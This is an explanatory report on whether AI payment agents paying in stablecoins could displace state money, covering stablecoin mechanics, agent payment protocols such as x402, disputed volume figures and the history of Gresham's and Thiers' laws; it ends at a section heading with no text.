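# Currency competition and monetary sovereignty when AI agents make the payments

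## Money, monetary sovereignty and three ways state money could be displaced

Currency competition is rivalry between monies that people in the same place could use for the same purpose, whether to pay, to save or to state prices. In most countries one money dominates, and its rival, if it has one, is usually a foreign currency such as the dollar. AI systems have recently begun to buy data, computing and services without a person approving each payment. They almost always pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens that a private company issues and promises to redeem at a fixed price in a state currency, usually one dollar. State money is money in a unit that a state defines, anchored by the liabilities of its central bank. Whether payments by AI systems could displace it depends on what money does and on what a state gains from having its own.

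A payment agent is an AI system that can decide on and start payments for a person or firm, called the principal. It uses the principal's money, within limits the principal sets. The mandate is the record of those limits: how much the agent may pay, to whom, and in which kinds of money.

Suppose a commodity trader in Lagos has a payment agent that needs rainfall records from Brazil. It finds a seller's agent in São Paulo, accepts a price of four dollars and pays in dollar tokens. No naira or reais change hands. The price is in dollars, a unit that the United States defines, but no American bank or public authority takes part in the transfer. Whose money do the two agents use, and does Nigeria, Brazil or the United States lose anything as a result?

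### The three functions of money

Money serves as a unit of account, in which people state prices, wages, debts and taxes; a medium of exchange, which buyers hand over to sellers; and a store of value, which people hold between payments. A single money usually serves all three functions, but different monies can serve different ones. In the Lagos purchase, the dollar was the unit of account and the token was the medium of exchange. The token also becomes a store of value if the São Paulo seller keeps it for a month. The trader may still keep its books, pay its staff and owe its taxes in naira.

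People can quote prices in dollars without owning any. According to *Anchoring trust in money* (2026), by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, what matters about a unit of account is that people collectively use the same one for economic calculation. A firm can quickly change its medium of exchange, but it gains little from changing its unit of account while its customers, lenders and tax office keep the old one.

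### Central bank money, bank deposits and stablecoins

Most modern money is a claim on somebody, and these claims form layers. The bottom layer is central bank money, which consists of cash and reserves, the balances that banks hold at the central bank. The layer above is bank deposits, which are banks' promises to pay central bank money on demand. Banks create new deposits when they lend. Households and firms mostly pay each other with deposits, and the only central bank money they normally use is cash.

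The BIS's *The next-generation monetary and financial system* (2025) breaks an ordinary bank payment into three account updates. Suppose a customer of one Lagos bank pays 10,000 naira to a customer of another. The payer's bank lowers her balance, the payee's bank raises his, and the Central Bank of Nigeria moves 10,000 naira of reserves from the first bank's account to the second's. The payee ends up with a larger claim on his own bank and no claim on hers, so he has no reason to care how sound her bank is.

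This arrangement produces the singleness of money, which means that all forms of one currency exchange at equal value. A naira at one bank is worth a naira at any other and a naira in cash. Supervision, deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank help maintain this equality. Private banknotes in the nineteenth-century United States often lacked it. The BIS recounts that notes far from their home state passed at a small discount that seemed harmless until confidence broke, when discounts widened abruptly and merchants refused unfamiliar notes. Bank deposits can lose singleness too, since balances above the insured limit may no longer be worth their full value if a bank fails.

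A stablecoin adds another layer of claims, less closely tied to central bank money. Whoever accepts one gets a claim on its issuer, with no matching transfer on a central bank's books. The BIS compares this to holding "red dollars" beside blue and white ones. Each color is a different company's promise, and a red dollar may trade above or below a blue one if people trust the two companies differently. Bitcoin is outside these layers because it is no one's liability, so its holder cannot redeem it with an issuer.

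### How a stablecoin works

A customer sends $100 from a bank account to the issuer, and the issuer creates 100 tokens on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common. The issuer now owes $100 and has $100 to invest. What it buys are its reserve assets, or backing (not to be confused with the reserves that banks hold at the central bank). The BIS traces the same $100 through the balance sheets of the banking system under three simple assumptions about the backing:

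- If the issuer leaves the money in banks, household deposits fall by $100 and the issuer's own deposits rise by $100. Banks have as much funding as before, but one large depositor, who may leave quickly, has replaced many small ones.
- If the issuer buys short-term government debt, the money passes to the sellers. In the BIS example, investment funds and other non-banks sell $75 of it and put the proceeds back into bank deposits, while banks sell the remaining $25. Total deposits fall by $25.
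- If the issuer may hold an account at the central bank and keeps everything there, banks lose $100 of deposits and $100 of reserves, and the issuer's account gains the $100.

In practice, stablecoin issuers mostly hold a mix of bank claims and government debt. In the United States, the GENIUS Act, the federal stablecoin law, requires one-for-one backing in a short list of assets that includes cash, insured deposits, balances at the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and short-dated Treasury debt. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, together with the bank regulator's detailed rule on reserves and redemption (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026).

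Once the tokens exist, they can change hands without the issuer doing anything. When the Lagos agent pays, the ledger records a transfer of four tokens from one address to another. The government debt backing them and all bank balances stay the same. The issuer can still freeze the tokens at a given address, and issuers have done so many times.

To redeem tokens, a holder returns them to the issuer, which destroys them and pays a dollar for each, selling backing assets if it is short of cash. According to the BIS, issuers must handle requests within one business day in Hong Kong and five in Singapore, redeem promptly and free of charge in the European Union, and redeem in good time, with fees announced beforehand, in the United States. Holders who cannot or do not go to the issuer sell their tokens at the market price, which can drift from a dollar. For this reason, the BIS finds that present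 stablecoins resemble shares in an exchange-traded fund more than a means of payment.

A stablecoin issuer also cannot create tokens by lending, as a bank creates deposits, because someone must pay in a dollar for each new token first. When cash is short, a bank can extend an overdraft and its central bank can supply the reserves to settle it, but a stablecoin issuer can only sell the assets it holds.

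### The powers that make up monetary sovereignty

Prates (2017) traces the first legal definition of monetary sovereignty to 1929, when the Permanent Court of International Justice decided a case about Serbian loans. Jones (2026), in *Money and Sovereignty*, follows a later and fuller definition by François Gianviti, under which a state has the right to issue currency that is legal tender in its territory, to determine and change the value of that currency, and to regulate the use of that currency and any other within its borders. Murau and van 't Klooster (2023), in *Rethinking Monetary Sovereignty*, note that central bankers still use the term by default in roughly this sense, to mean a state's ability to issue and regulate its own currency.

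Monetary sovereignty here means four practical powers. A list of rights would be less useful for studying displacement, because a state can keep every right and still lose practical power when its residents stop using its money. A state can have more or less of each power. Jones likewise puts countries on a continuum, with the United States alone at one end and Ecuador, which relies solely on the US dollar, near the other.

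A state's other monetary powers depend on its power to define the unit of account. Nigeria, for example, defines the naira, collects taxes in it and can let its value fall against other currencies. When the naira falls, every price and wage set in it immediately becomes cheaper to foreigners, without anyone renegotiating a contract. A country whose firms set prices in dollars cannot make that adjustment.

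Issuers of money earn seigniorage, the income they make because people hold their money at little or no interest. If the public holds an amount M on which the issuer pays interest at rate d, and the issuer's assets earn rate r, its yearly seigniorage is about (r − d) × M, less running costs. With r at 4 percent and d at zero, $1,000 of banknotes brings in $40 a year. A stablecoin issuer earns the same $40 on $1,000 of tokens, since issuers pay holders nothing directly and the main regulatory regimes restrict them from doing so. Seigniorage depends on the balance held, so an issuer earns no more from a token when payment agents transfer it a thousand times in a day than when it stays in one account.

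Who collects this income depends on how the money is designed. Commercial banks already take a share by paying little interest on deposits. Cecchetti, Niepelt and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Money*, argue that wide use of dollar tokens outside the United States in effect privatizes seigniorage, because the interest on the backing goes to the issuer instead of to domestic banks, central banks or finance ministries. The US Treasury also gains, because issuers buy its debt, which helps it borrow cheaply. If issuers had to keep their backing in central bank accounts that pay no interest, the income would return to the central bank.

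A central bank sets interest rates through the terms on which banks borrow or hold its reserves, and banks pass rate changes on to loans and deposits. This gives it influence only over saving and borrowing in its own currency. The Central Bank of Nigeria can make naira credit more expensive, but a Lagos firm that saves and borrows in dollars responds mainly to the Federal Reserve. Even in the United States, a dollar token that pays no interest somewhat weakens the effect of rate changes. When rates rise, holders still earn nothing on the token, so the rise affects them only by making other assets more attractive.

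Lending in a crisis is the power that states use least often. When depositors all want their money at once, a solvent bank may be unable to sell its good loans in time to pay them. The central bank can lend against those loans without running out of money, because it lends its own liabilities. It cannot do the same with money that someone else issues. Nigeria's central bank can create naira without limit, but it can lend only the dollars it already holds or can borrow. Stablecoins typically have no lender of last resort, which Cecchetti and colleagues call their fundamental weakness.

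### Private-issuer, foreign-currency and non-state displacement

Private-issuer displacement occurs when private tokens denominated in a state's own unit replace its bank deposits or cash, as when Americans move their checking balances into dollar tokens. In foreign-currency displacement, another state's money replaces domestic money, whether as banknotes, deposits or tokens. In non-state displacement, a unit that no state defines, such as bitcoin or a unit of computing, would replace state money. The three kinds of displacement affect the four powers quite differently.

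| Displacement | Who loses | Defining the unit | Seigniorage | Setting interest rates | Lending in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private-issuer: dollar tokens replace dollar deposits or cash | The United States and its banks | Kept | Passes in part to token issuers | Kept, with a weaker hold on token balances | Kept, but token issuers have no assured access |
| Foreign-currency: dollars replace naira | Nigeria | Lost | Passes to US authorities, banks or token issuers | Passes to the Federal Reserve | Limited to dollars held or borrowed |
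| Non-state: bitcoin replaces dollars or naira | Every state whose money it replaces | Lost | Passes to whoever obtains the new coins | Lost, and no one acquires it | Lost, and no one acquires it |

Each entry applies only to the part of the economy that has switched. The entries in the bitcoin row would be different for a unit of computing that one company issued and managed, since that company could acquire some of the powers the state had lost.

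Jones argues that even the American position is less secure than it looks. She says stablecoins compete with dollars, expand private credit beyond official control, allow issuers to take what amount to deposits without bank regulation, and let users avoid restrictions on moving dollars. These are serious losses of control over who issues and uses dollars. But the dollar remains the unit of account, and the United States could regain much of that control by regulating issuers, as it has begun to do. Nigeria has no comparable remedy against a foreign issuer whose tokens circulate on a public ledger.

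One token can cause two of these displacements at once. The four tokens in the Lagos trader's account are foreign currency for Nigeria and, for the United States, privately issued dollars that might otherwise have been a deposit at an American bank. Nigeria's loss from the purchase depends on what the trader would have used instead. If it would have paid from a dollar bank account, the tokens displaced no naira and changed only which private company owed the dollars. If the tokens replaced a naira balance, Nigeria lost a little seigniorage and a little control over interest rates. Brazil's loss depends on whether the seller exchanges the tokens for reais or keeps them. Neither country lost its unit of account through one sale of rainfall data. The BIS expects that loss to come later, if people who first held foreign tokens as savings go on to settle a large share of their transactions in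 them.

In this report, an agent that pays in dollar tokens counts as using the dollar as its unit. *Understanding Stablecoins*, an International Monetary Fund paper (Adrian, Bains and colleagues, 2025), likewise distinguishes stablecoins, whose price is expressed in the currency of their denomination, from bitcoin, which is valued in its own units. Payments in dollar tokens are therefore not a move away from state units, however many of them agents make. Even when an agent pays in bitcoin, the dollar remains the unit if the seller quotes a price in dollars and converts it at the moment of sale. Non-state displacement would begin when sellers set prices and borrowers took on debts in bitcoin or in hours of computing, and let the dollar equivalent change from day to day.

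## How software agents pay each other, and how much

Suppose the Lagos agent needs only one day of rainfall records, for which the São Paulo seller charges one cent. It would probably pay through x402, an open standard that the American crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. The standard is named after 402, "Payment Required", one of the status codes that web servers attach to their replies, like 404 for a missing page. Engineers set the code aside in the 1990s so that people could pay for individual web pages, but fixed card fees were too high for such small payments, and the code went almost unused.

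### One x402 payment from request to delivery

1. The agent requests the records from the seller's server, much as a browser requests a page. It needs no account or password.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms. In the worked example in the x402 specification, the price is 10,000 units of USDC, a dollar stablecoin that the American company Circle issues. Each unit is a millionth of a dollar, so the price is one cent. The reply also gives the seller's address, the blockchain to use and a time limit of 60 seconds.
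3. The agent signs an authorization with its wallet's private key and repeats the request with the authorization attached. The authorization contains the payer's address, the payee's address, the amount, a start and end time, and a random number. It resembles a check for one payee and one amount that expires after about a minute.
4. The server usually passes the authorization to a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain for the seller. The facilitator checks the signature, the agent's balance, the amount, the time window and the match with the seller's terms. It also simulates the transfer to make sure that it would succeed.
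5. The facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain and pays the network's fee. The USDC software there moves one cent from the agent's address to the seller's and rejects any later authorization with the same random number, so nobody can cash it twice. According to Cloudflare's *x402* documentation, the facilitator never holds the money.
6. The server sends the records, together with confirmation of the transfer.

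The exchange takes about a second, and no person approves it. The x402 specification leaves budgets to the buyer's software, so the mandate is kept in the agent's wallet and the seller never sees it. The basic scheme also doesn't link payment to delivery. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), a proposal for refundable payments, cites an analysis of x402 in which a dishonest buyer obtains a service without paying and a dishonest seller takes payment without delivering. Either fraud would matter little on a one-cent payment but a lot on a thousand-dollar order for computing.

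The message format does not require payment in dollars. A seller can specify a standard currency code instead of a token, and the specification includes suggested labels for American and European bank-transfer networks. In principle, a seller could ask for payment in reais through a Brazilian bank, but the specification describes settlement in detail only for blockchain tokens.

### What other payment systems authorize

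A valid x402 signature shows that the agent's wallet agreed to a transfer, but not that the trader wanted the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides evidence of the trader's intent through signed records called mandates. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), one mandate covers the checkout and another covers the payment. Both carry a digital fingerprint of the same shopping cart, so an agent cannot use approval for one cart to pay for another. If the trader is absent, the agent works from an open mandate that sets limits in advance, and each later purchase must link back to it. A credential provider, such as a wallet company, checks the payment mandate and issues a credential for that payment.

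The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets an AI assistant buy from an ordinary online shop. The shop keeps control of the checkout and uses its existing payment processor. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) lists the limits on the credential the assistant presents: an amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time. Engineers call this credential a token too, but it only permits a charge to an account and has no value of its own.

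Stripe built the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) with Tempo, a blockchain for payments, and launched it in March 2026. An agent can pay for each request separately or open a session. In a session, the agent locks up a sum on the blockchain, the seller tracks the agent's use off the blockchain, and the two settle later. MPP also works with other kinds of money. Visa wrote a specification for paying by card. Lightspark extended MPP to Lightning, a network for fast bitcoin payments, according to the blockchain data company Dune.

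Card companies have also adapted their systems. Mastercard Agent Pay gives the agent a substitute for the card number and limits what it may buy. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of agent payments on blockchains, that the card network still authorizes every purchase separately, which suits a hotel booking better than a thousand data queries. Visa has a tool, still in testing in March 2026, that lets agents make card payments from the command line.

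| System | What the agent receives or gives permission for | Money that settles the payment |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | One transfer to one address within a short time | Almost always USDC |
| AP2 | One purchase, or later purchases within signed limits | Bank money by card, or stablecoins |
| ACP | One checkout at one merchant, up to a set amount | Bank money through the merchant's processor |
| MPP | One charge, or metered use during a session | Stablecoins, bank money by card, or bitcoin |
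| Card networks' agent services | Card purchases within the principal's limits, each authorized separately | Bank money in the currencies of the card and the merchant |

These systems overlap. For example, Google has built x402 into AP2 as one way to pay, so an agent could prove its principal's consent under AP2 and then settle in USDC. Predicting which protocol will win is therefore not enough to predict which money agents will use.

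### The cost of a one-cent purchase

American processors commonly list a fee of 2.9 percent plus 30 cents for online card payments. At that rate, a seller who charged one cent by card would owe the processor 30.03 cents. The seller would lose money on any sale below about 31 cents, even if the goods cost nothing to supply.

Tokens are much cheaper than cards for payments this small. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), a study by the blockchain data company Bitquery, reports a median payment of 0.6 cents in August 2026 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built. The network fee was 0.12 cents, roughly a fifth of that. On a one-cent purchase, the fee is 12 percent of the price, compared with about 3,000 percent by card. The seller still receives the full cent because the facilitator pays the fee. Bitquery found only one facilitator on Base that included its own charge in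 payments, so the others must bill their customers separately or absorb the loss. These figures also exclude what the trader pays to convert naira into USDC and what the seller pays to convert USDC into reais.

Cards cost much less per purchase when the buyer combines purchases. If the agent prepays $10 by card for a thousand queries, the processor takes 59 cents, or 0.059 cents per query. That is about half the network fee on a thousand separate token payments, though token payments can also be combined, as in an MPP session. A card is therefore practical for a thousand purchases from a regular supplier, though not for a single one-cent purchase from an unfamiliar one.

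*The honest number behind AI agent payments*, an article by Levine, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z crypto, describes three early sellers: Firecrawl, which collects web pages for one cent per query; Browserbase, which rents out browser sessions; and Freepik, which generates images. All three also accept cards, but customers who use the x402 payment protocol can buy once without opening an account or subscribing.

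### How much the agent decides

*Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, describes a range of autonomy for agents that make payments. At the low end, the user gives an explicit order and fixes the amount and the means of payment, so the agent makes no decisions about money and only carries out the order. At the high end, the agent chooses the means of payment, the timing and the settlement route, and pays within its mandate without asking again. In the extreme case, it starts payments in response to signals from other software, with no explicit involvement by the user.

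The Bundesbank expects principals to limit agents by capping amounts or listing permitted means of payment, much as a direct-debit mandate limits what a company may collect. If the Lagos trader permits only USDC, its agent can choose the seller but not the currency. An agent's own choice affects currency competition only when both its mandate and the seller allow more than one money.

### How much money moves through x402

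Anyone can inspect every x402 settlement on a public blockchain, but the record does not show who or what decided to pay. A scheduled script that buys the same weather report every hour leaves the same trace as an AI system that compared five suppliers. An operator can also send a cent back and forth between two of its own wallets for almost nothing, and has a reason to do so because public rankings order services by payment count.

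In *Who's Actually Paying?*, published by TRM Labs, a firm that traces blockchain payments, Hodge (2026) tries to separate these cases unusually explicitly. Hodge added up the transfers that known x402 facilitators handled on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains from May 2025 to September 2026. They totaled $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements, or about 26 cents each. Hodge then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This left $25.62 million, about half of the value.

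Hodge applied two tests to the payments that remained after screening. The permissive test counted a payer as a possible agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required the payer to keep up this pattern for months, and either to appear in a public registry of agents or to have paid more than one seller. Over sixteen months, roughly $150,000 passed the strict test and $1.9 million passed the permissive one, or 0.6 and 7.5 percent of the value that remained after screening.

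Both steps can include too much or exclude too much. An operator can evade the test for self-payment by using two addresses, and can pass as ten buyers by using ten. A real specialist seller with nine customers is excluded. Hodge concedes that requiring varied prices may undercount agents, because an agent that always buys one service at one price looks like a script. The strict test, which requires registration, excludes even more agents, since registration is voluntary and most do not register. Varied prices also do not prove that the payer is an AI system. Bitquery followed one wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments in 52 days, at 183,820 different prices, all to the same address.

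The finding about currency is firmer, because the blockchain records the asset in every transfer. Hodge found that 99.6 percent of the unscreened value settled in USDC. The rest came to about $210,000, so units that no state defines made up at most 0.4 percent of x402 payments by value. Because nearly every seller in the main catalog asks for USDC, the figure is weak evidence of what agents would pick if they had a choice. The sums are also tiny. If every seller had kept every token it ever received, Circle would earn about $2.1 million a year on the $52.7 million at 4 percent interest.

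### Why the published totals disagree

A study that Visa commissioned with the analytics firm Artemis counts about $15.0 million in 109.6 million x402 transactions from the system's launch to 21 April 2026. This excludes tests and apparent wash trades (payments that an operator makes to itself to inflate activity). For MPP, then a few weeks old, the study counts about $25,000 in 115,000 transactions. These totals give an average payment of about 14 cents on x402 and 22 cents on MPP, although Visa describes the average on both as "a fraction of a cent". That description would fit a median much better. Most payments are tiny, as Bitquery's median of 0.6 cents on Base suggests, and a few larger ones raise the average.

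Artemis's filter looks for wallets that repeatedly pay themselves or pass funds around in a circle. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that the filter flagged an average of 64 percent of transactions between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90 percent on the worst day. Artemis keeps the exact rules secret so that operators cannot design around them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how many genuine payments the filter discards. The filter does not test whether the payer is an AI, so an ordinary script that makes a real purchase stays in the total. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* gives a later estimate from Visa and Artemis that roughly 4,000 wallets account for about 90 percent of the adjusted spending.

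Levine compares three totals for the same thirty days. Bloomberg reported $24 million, a figure from the x402 project's website. Blockchain data from Allium gave about $3 million, and Artemis's filter reduced the amount to $1.6 million. Levine takes the spread as a sign that measurement is still immature.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which transfers belong to x402. The signed authorization in step 3 is an older method that anyone can use, with or without an agent. Bitquery counted $2.59 billion in successful USDC transfers of this kind on five blockchains in August 2026, about fifty times what Hodge found in sixteen months. A single contract that people use to move USDC between blockchains accounted for 88 percent of that total. Hodge avoids most of this problem by counting only transfers through known x402 facilitators, but this method misses any facilitator that is not on the list.

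Bitquery identifies agents mainly by the price and destination of their payments, and attributes payments of about a cent or less to them. It estimates that these payments totaled about $57,000 on Base and Polygon in August. That is probably too low even by its own method, because its address records show the same total for a single repeating loop of one-cent payments on Polygon. The price limit also excludes an agent that spends two dollars on computing, but includes any script that pays fractions of a cent. Two repeating relationships, the Polygon loop and the busy wallet on Base, made up 83 percent of the payments that Bitquery attributed to agents.

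These loops are a reason for caution about the growth figures from Chainalysis, another blockchain analytics company. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports the company's finding that cumulative x402 payments on Base rose from about 1,500 by mid-2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87 percent were for less than ten cents. Chainalysis also found that the median time from a wallet's first deposit to its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and that about 90 percent of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71 percent a year earlier.

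Chainalysis interprets the repeat deposits as a sign that developers now fund continuing work instead of one-off experiments. That may be right, and repeat deposits are better evidence than a raw count. But an operator filling hundreds of its own wallets on a schedule would produce the same quick spending and regular deposits. The number of payments can also rise while their total value stays small. In the week of 17 August 2026, x402 carried 8.7 million transfers, its highest weekly count of the year, worth $367,950 in total (Cryptopolitan, 2026), or about four cents each.

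Some of the trade is real. Bitquery found that about 1,300 sellers on Base took ten or more payments in July, and roughly three quarters of them were still trading in August. Among sellers with at least a thousand payments, 97 percent were still trading. The median seller, however, earned only $2.50 for the month. The evidence so far suggests that x402 has a small group of regular users and a large amount of circular traffic, but the share of AI systems in each is unknown.

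### Agent payments by card

None of these totals includes card payments by agents. Dune's *agentic payments* dataset, for instance, covers only the MPP payments that settle on the Tempo blockchain, not those made off-chain. Banks and card networks record card purchases but do not publish them individually. USDC's 99.6 percent share is therefore a share of x402 payments only. Its share of all agent purchases is unknown but must be lower.

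It could be much lower. Visa divides agent commerce into small payments between programs, which it expects stablecoins to handle, and consumer-sized purchases such as flights and subscriptions, which it expects to stay on cards. Visa earns money from cards, so it has an interest in that forecast, but the fee arithmetic supports it. A $300 airline ticket is worth about 2,200 average x402 payments in Visa's count. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* cites a McKinsey estimate that agents could arrange up to $1 trillion of American consumer retail revenue by 2030. If agents arranged even a hundredth of that and shoppers kept paying by card, the card payments would far exceed everything x402 has carried so far.

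Agents' use of cards is also small for now. The Bundesbank finds that agent payments of all kinds have only a slight market share, and that many of the consumer services already in use are still tests or pilots. Card payments by agents would also affect money differently. When the Lagos agent books a flight with the trader's naira card, the bank debits a naira account, and the card network converts the sum if the airline wants another currency. The trader therefore holds and spends state money throughout.

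## When bad money drives out good, and when good money drives out bad

Under Gresham's law, people who hold two kinds of money spend the worse one and keep the better one, so the better money disappears from circulation. Thiers' law describes the opposite outcome, in which people abandon the worse money and pay with the better. Which law applies depends on whether the exchange rate between the two monies can move and whether sellers may refuse one of them.

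### Gresham's law

Gresham's law applies only when sellers must accept two monies at a fixed rate that differs from the market rate. The popular version, "bad money drives out good", leaves out this condition. The economist Henry Dunning Macleod named the law in 1858 after Thomas Gresham, a financial agent of the English Crown, but the idea is much older. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland (2005) quotes an anonymous pamphlet of 1696, according to which people with two coins equal "by denomination, but not intrinsically" spend the less valuable one and hoard the other as far as they can.

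Suppose a kingdom's old shilling contains 10 grams of silver and its new shilling 8 grams, and the law makes every seller take either coin as one shilling. A merchant who owes 100 shillings and has 100 coins of each kind will pay with the new ones, because she then keeps 1,000 grams of silver instead of 800. If she has only old coins, she can melt 100 of them and have the mint turn the silver into 125 new shillings, then pay her debt with 100 and keep 25. If the mint charges 10 percent, she still keeps 12. The new coin is "bad" only in that the law overvalues it, treating 8 grams of silver as if they were 10.

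If sellers may set a separate price for each coin, the merchant's advantage disappears. Li (2009), in *After the Great Debasement, 1544-51*, uses the same proportions, in which the bad coin has four fifths of the metal and prices in it must therefore be a quarter higher. A coat then costs 100 old shillings or 125 new ones, and both sums contain 1,000 grams of silver. The buyer has no reason to prefer one coin, so both can circulate.

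### Thiers' law

The economist Peter Bernholz named the opposite case, in which good money drives out bad, after Adolphe Thiers, a French politician and historian. It can occur when the exchange rate floats and sellers may refuse the worse money. According to a review of Bernholz's book published by the IMF (2003), Thiers' law and Gresham's law can both operate in the same inflation. At first, paper money drives out coins and foreign currency. Later, the public distrusts the paper so much that no one accepts it, and the better money returns.

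This reversal requires both a floating rate and a currency that loses value so fast that people no longer want to hold it. With a floating rate alone, people can go on using a weak currency at a lower exchange rate. Bernholz defines hyperinflation as price rises of 50 percent or more a month. At 50 percent a month, money loses about 9 percent of its value in a week, so a shopkeeper who restocks weekly needs a margin of about 10 percent just to replace what he sold. At 10 percent inflation a year, the weekly loss is about 0.2 percent, and few shopkeepers would change currency to avoid it.

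The economist Robert Mundell thought Thiers' version described history better. *Currency Competition and Inflation Convergence* (Gruben and McLeod, 2004) quotes his view that strong currencies have historically driven out weak ones.

### The Great Debasement of English coins

Henry VIII needed money for his wars with France and Scotland, so from 1544 he sharply reduced the silver in English coins. Silver coins with a face value of one pound contained 153 grams of pure silver in 1526, but only 26 grams by April 1551, under his son Edward VI. According to mint figures in *After the debasement (1544-51)* (Li, 2025), a pound weight of silver in the coins of 1526 had a face value of £2.43, while the mint paid £6 for the same amount of silver in April 1551. Melting the old coins would therefore have been very profitable. The old coins became scarce, as Gresham's law predicts.

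The years after 1551 are a harder test. In August 1551 the government halved the face value of all debased coins, and in October the mint began to strike fine silver again. The table compares the coins people could use. The mint paid about £3.20 for a pound weight of silver, so melting coins was profitable only if the coins containing that much silver had a total face value below £3.20.

| Coin | Pure silver in £1 of coins | Face value of a pound weight of silver | Outcome |
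|---|---|---|---|
| Debased coins of 1545–47 | 155.5 g | £2.40 | Probably left circulation |
| Most debased coins of 1547–51 | 103.7 g | £3.60 | Stayed in use |
| Most debased coins, from April 1551 | 51.8 g | £7.20 | Stayed in use |
| Fine coins, from October 1551 | 114.6 g | £3.26 | Disputed |

The fine coins contained more than twice as much silver as the worst ones of the same face value. Melting them at home was unprofitable, but hoarding or exporting them should have been profitable. Sir John Price complained to Queen Mary that "the best money is ever picked and carried over", meaning abroad. Yet Thomas Stanley, a senior mint official, estimated in January 1559 that £470,000 of the fine coins of Edward and Mary remained, alongside £1.2 million in debased silver. He estimated that £100,000 of the fine coins were Edward's, more than two thirds of the about £145,000 that the mint had struck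 over five years earlier.

Li concluded in 2009 that Gresham's law was "rather ineffective" in this period, based on exchange rates and the coins that came in at the recoinage of 1560. The survival figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Stanley's total is one official's estimate and may include good coins that people had hoarded, as Gresham's law predicts they would.

Many people also could not tell which coins to hoard. The usual test of purity was accurate only to two or three percentage points, and a balance and a set of weights cost a master mason between five and eight days' wages. Li argues that merchants weighed coins while most people counted them. During the recoinage, officers therefore stamped the better debased coins with a portcullis and the worst with a greyhound, and the government gave each kind its own value. Coins that had all passed for sixpence now passed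 for 4½ or 2¼ pence. At these values, a pound in either kind contained about 138 grams of silver. The Crown could now afford to replace them with fine coins, which contained 115 grams per pound.

### Gold and silver in eighteenth-century Britain

A bimetallic system fixes the exchange rate between gold and silver coins, but the market rate between the metals moves. In 1717 Isaac Newton, as Master of the Mint, valued the gold guinea at 21 silver shillings, which was more silver than the gold would buy abroad.

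Suppose, in round numbers, that an ounce of gold exchanged for 15 ounces of silver in London and 14.5 in Amsterdam. A trader could bring an ounce of gold to London, exchange it for coins containing 15 ounces of silver, and ship them to Amsterdam. There he could buy an ounce of gold and have half an ounce of silver left, a gain of about 3 percent before shipping costs. Silver coins left Britain, the mint struck hardly any for a century, and the country ended up on a gold standard that no one had planned. Gold was the bad money in this case because London overvalued it, although the guineas themselves were sound.

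### Hyperinflation in Germany and Zimbabwe

By 1923 German marks were losing value so quickly that people stopped taking them for goods, and farmers held back food. Bagus (2017), in *Review of Monetary Regimes and Inflation*, summarizes Bernholz's explanation of the switch to other money. In a hyperinflation, prices rise faster than the money supply. If the supply doubles while prices triple, all the notes together buy a third less than before. People make up for this lost purchasing power by spending notes faster, bartering, and using gold, silver and foreign currency. Bernholz calls the result an "unplanned currency reform".

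The change also affects the government, because taxes lose much of their value between the day it sets them and the day it spends them. Zimbabwe's government responded to hyperinflation by accepting taxes in US dollars, which gave legal recognition to a switch that shops had already made. The German government refused foreign currency for reasons of prestige and introduced a new domestic money, the Rentenmark, in 1923. Both countries fit Thiers' law, but only Zimbabwe's government adopted the foreign money. In Germany, foreign money replaced the mark in many payments, but only temporarily.

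### Whether good money can circulate at a premium

Rolnick and Weber (1986), in *Gresham's law or Gresham's fallacy?*, argue that Gresham's law is not a law, because they find no convincing explanation for it and many exceptions. If a coin is worth more than its face value, people can trade it at a premium instead of hiding it. In their view, the transaction cost determines which they do. A merchant can easily add 3 percent to the value of a large gold coin, but a shopper cannot get three hundredths of a penny in change. They therefore expect undervalued small coins to disappear and undervalued large ones to circulate at a premium.

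The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) cites two examples, the French Revolution and the American Civil War, in which both good and bad money seem to have circulated. But Greenfield and Rockoff re-examined the American cases and concluded that bad money had driven out good. Both theories predict that British silver would vanish, because it was used mainly for small payments, so that case does not settle the dispute.

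Selgin (1996), in *Salvaging Gresham's Law*, replies that coercive legal tender laws prevent the premium by making it risky for sellers to tell buyers which money they prefer. Suppose the seller of the coat wants 1,000 grams of silver but may name only one price in shillings. If he asks for 100, the buyer pays in new coins and he receives 800 grams. If he asks for 125, paying in old coins would cost her 1,250 grams, so she again pays in new ones. Whatever price he names, she gives up less silver by paying in bad coins. Selgin describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides might prefer to trade in good money but end up using bad.

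Revolutionary France had an extreme law of this kind. According to the IMF, a buyer could be sent to the galleys for years just for asking which currency to pay in. People still eventually refused the paper money. Legal compulsion can delay the effect of Thiers' law, but it did not prevent it in France.

Velde, Weber and Wright (1999), in *A Model of Commodity Money, with Applications to Gresham's Law*, show that imperfect information also matters. In their model, people bargain over light and heavy coins that they cannot always tell apart. Depending on conditions, both kinds circulate, only one does, or neither does. When both circulate, people may value them by weight or by count. So Gresham's law holds in some circumstances and fails in others.

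In all these accounts, good money disappears only when a law, ignorance or the trouble of calculating a second price stops sellers from charging more for bad money. Payment agents can do this calculation with almost no effort, and the market prices of tokens are public. The remaining obstacles are rules that impose a single price and uncertainty about how much a token's issuer can pay.

### Two dollar tokens with different risks

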